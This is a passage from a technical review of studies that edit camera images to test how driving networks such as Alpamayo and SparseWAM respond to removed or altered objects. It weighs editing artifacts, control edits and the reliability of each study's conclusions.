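| Preservation of the rest of the image | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |
| Average | 3.40 | 3.65 | 4.61 |

ObjectClear, which looks for an object's shadow and reflection outside the mask, scored highest on every question. Its lead over RORem was largest for shadows and reflections, at 1.23 points. This is an unusually careful way to choose an editing tool, and other researchers could easily copy it.

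None of the questions covers consistency between frames. DiffuEraser is a video tool designed to keep the filled-in area consistent over time, while ObjectClear edits each image separately. If the generated road texture changes from one frame to the next, a network that receives several frames might respond to the change as if it were movement, and annotators who judge single frames would not notice the change.

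After editing, the researchers excluded a scene if the object was still visible, if something else in the image still revealed it, or if the fill had a substantial fault. The edits covered 157 objects (1,332 masks) for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 objects (1,403 masks) for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 objects (511 masks) for AutoVLA. Each model's edited objects came from fewer than half of the 349 events. Some of the other events had no single removable object, and some edits failed the checks, but the researchers don't report how many there were of each. If crowded scenes failed more often, the results come from simpler scenes than the original set.

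### What the removals showed

After the edits, no model described the removed object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that the removals worked, because a leftover bumper or shadow would probably have led at least one model to mention the object.

The planned paths did not always match the new reasoning. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning first described moving slightly right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was removed, the reasoning described moving slightly left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same.

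Manalu and colleagues describe how they measured path changes after removing objects, but give no table of the results. Readers therefore can't tell how far a typical removal moved the path, or compare that distance with how far the path moves after an edit that removes nothing important.

The study uses a paraphrase as a placebo edit for text but has no placebo edit for images. Instead, it expresses image effects as a fraction of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

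Blanking the cameras is a poor standard for judging the size of other effects, because almost any other change looks small beside it. Black images from a moving car are a very unusual input, and the resulting path may be far from anything the network would normally plan. Blanking moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 m on average and its end point by 9.26 m. Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning moved the end point by 2.09 m more than a paraphrase did. That is only 23% of the end-point shift from blanking, but a sideways shift of two metres could be enough to leave the lane.

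There are also several ways to remove a camera image. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving model both with random noise in place of the image and with no image at all. There is no reason to expect these to move a path by the same distance as a black image, so a percentage based on any of the three partly depends on which one was used. None of them shows how the network reacts to a patch of invented road.

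In both studies, the network also still received the car's recorded motion, so an unchanged path may reflect braking or steering that had already begun.

### Other studies with partial controls

Few other driving studies that edit camera images include a placebo. *Beyond the Leaderboard* is the clearest exception, as it inpaints patches of empty road. Two others include comparisons that partly control for editing effects.

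Gagvani and colleagues made 615 edited images from Waymo recordings. A vision-language model proposed a change suited to each scene, and the editing model FireRed-Image-Edit carried it out. They turned 193 traffic lights from green to red and 95 from red to green, added 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs, and made smaller numbers of other edits. The planner received the same past motion and route instruction each time.

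Editing lights both to red and to green helps because many artifacts should shift the plan the same way in both cases. Suppose turning lights red lowers the planned speed by 5.0 m/s and turning them green raises it by 3.0 m/s. If the artifact has the same effect in both cases and the light has equal and opposite effects, the light's effect is half the difference, 4.0 m/s, and the artifact's effect is half the sum, −1.0 m/s. In the examples that Gagvani and colleagues show, red lights shorten the path and green lights lengthen it. A planner that became more cautious after any edit wouldn't lengthen its path when the light turned green. However, the two groups of edits come from different scenes, and a car at a red light is often already stationary, so the light's effects may not be equal.

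They also adjusted some of the planner's internal features without editing any image. Turning up features that responded to a new red light, stop sign or pedestrian tended to increase braking. This supports the image results with a method that can't leave artifacts in the pixels, but the link was weak. The direction matched 61% of the time, where chance would give about 50%, and the correlation was 0.17.

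Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that "imperfect edits may confound feature attribution", and they publish some of their failed edits. In one, the editor added a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted several parked cars. If the planner had changed its path there, any of these changes could have been the cause.

In *SparseWAM*, Yang and colleagues made 400 image pairs for each of four edits: removing the car ahead, adding a pedestrian, turning day into night and adding rain. They measured how far each edit moved an encoder's description z of the image, relative to its original length:

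S = |z(edited) − z(original)| / |z(original)|.

| Encoder | S, object edits | S, night and rain edits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseWAM | 0.736 | 0.520 | 1.41 |
| DINOv2 | 0.297 | 0.692 | 0.43 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.189 | 0.551 | 0.34 |
| Wan2.2 VAE | 0.206 | 1.061 | 0.19 |

All four encoders received the same edited images, so differences in edit quality can't explain why their ratios differ. But SparseWAM's encoder learned from planning, which may have made it more sensitive to anything unusual in the lane ahead, including a smear. Yang and colleagues also measured changes in the description, not in the planned path.

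Two annotators checked every *SparseWAM* edit for completeness, changes elsewhere in the scene and visible faults, and rejected only 1.82% of the first attempts. *TrafficImag* (2026) found higher failure rates when it tested image editors on roadside traffic scenes. The best editor, GPT Image 2, failed in 10.0% of vehicle removals and 23.3% of insertions. *TrafficImag* required insertions to have the right lane, heading, size, lighting and contact with the road, which may explain part of the difference. If Gemini's removals in Counter-nuScenes failed as often as GPT Image 2's did in *TrafficImag*, about 300 of the 3,062 would be faulty.

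| | Panda and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues | Gagvani and colleagues | Yang and colleagues (*SparseWAM*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tool | Gemini | ObjectClear | FireRed-Image-Edit | FLUX.2-klein |
| Shadow removal | No check reported | Part of the tool, with a human check | No check reported | Not a separate criterion |
| Quality check | None reported | Tool ratings, then a check of the final edits | Limits on proposed edits; examples of failures | Two annotators for every image |
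| Control edit | None | Paraphrase for text, none for images | Partial: lights changed in both directions | Partial: night and rain |
| Repeated network seeds | Three | Three, paired by scene | Not needed, as the planner doesn't sample | Not needed, as the encoder doesn't sample |
| Other inputs | Recorded motion, one still frame, other cameras blank | Recorded motion, all cameras and frames | Recorded motion and route, one camera | None |

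Another option is to avoid image editing. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects one at a time in the CARLA simulator and measures how the driving changes. The planner, PlanT 2.0, receives a list of objects instead of camera images. As in the ChauffeurNet test, removing an object therefore leaves no gap to fill, but the test doesn't cover networks that drive from camera images.

### Which conclusions survive?

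In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, editing artifacts had 5–17% as much effect as removing a pedestrian. Removing a person in Counter-nuScenes moved the path by 0.458 m on average, so artifacts with the same relative effect would move it by 0.02–0.08 m. The gap left by a removed person is harder to fill on a busy street than on an empty road, so a cautious reader might also consider an editing effect of 0.25 m.

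Artifacts could raise the average for one type of object and lower it for another. The order of two averages is therefore reliable only if they differ by more than twice the editing effect.

| Claim about Alpamayo 1 | Gap in mean AD (m) | Safe at 0.08 m? | Safe at 0.25 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights matter more than green ones | 0.529 | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| Buses matter more than cars | 0.315 | Yes | No |
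| Traffic lights matter more than cars | 0.134 | No | No |
| Traffic lights matter more than people | 0.024 | No | No |

This test is strict, because artifacts would rarely push two averages in opposite directions by the full amount. It also leaves out sampling noise, which matters most for the 47 buses. The broader claim that Alpamayo 1 responds to some objects is fairly safe, because removing people moved its path by at least 0.643 m in a quarter of cases, far more than would be expected from the artifacts in *Beyond the Leaderboard*.

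The claim that the network responds strongly to objects a human driver would ignore is much less secure. If an object is irrelevant, its object effect is close to zero, so artifacts and noise account for nearly all of the measured change. Selecting the most surprising results from 3,062 edits also tends to pick out the largest errors. Panda and colleagues conclude that results are reliable for whole classes but not for individual objects.

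The mismatch between reasoning and path that Manalu and colleagues found depends less on the quality of the edits, because they compared the text and the path that a model produced from the same image. An artifact might change both, but a path that contradicts the manoeuvre stated in the text is still a mismatch.

Unedited scenes support this finding too. Alpamayo-R1's path ended on the side given in its reasoning in 59 of 121 cases, about as often as expected by chance, compared with 66 of 74 for AutoVLA on the same dataset. But this difference may partly reflect the manoeuvres the models describe. The Alpamayo models often describe a slight move within the lane, and on a road that curves left, a car can move slightly right within its lane and still end up to the left of where it started. Measuring sideways movement from the centre of the lane would remove that problem without requiring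 edited images.
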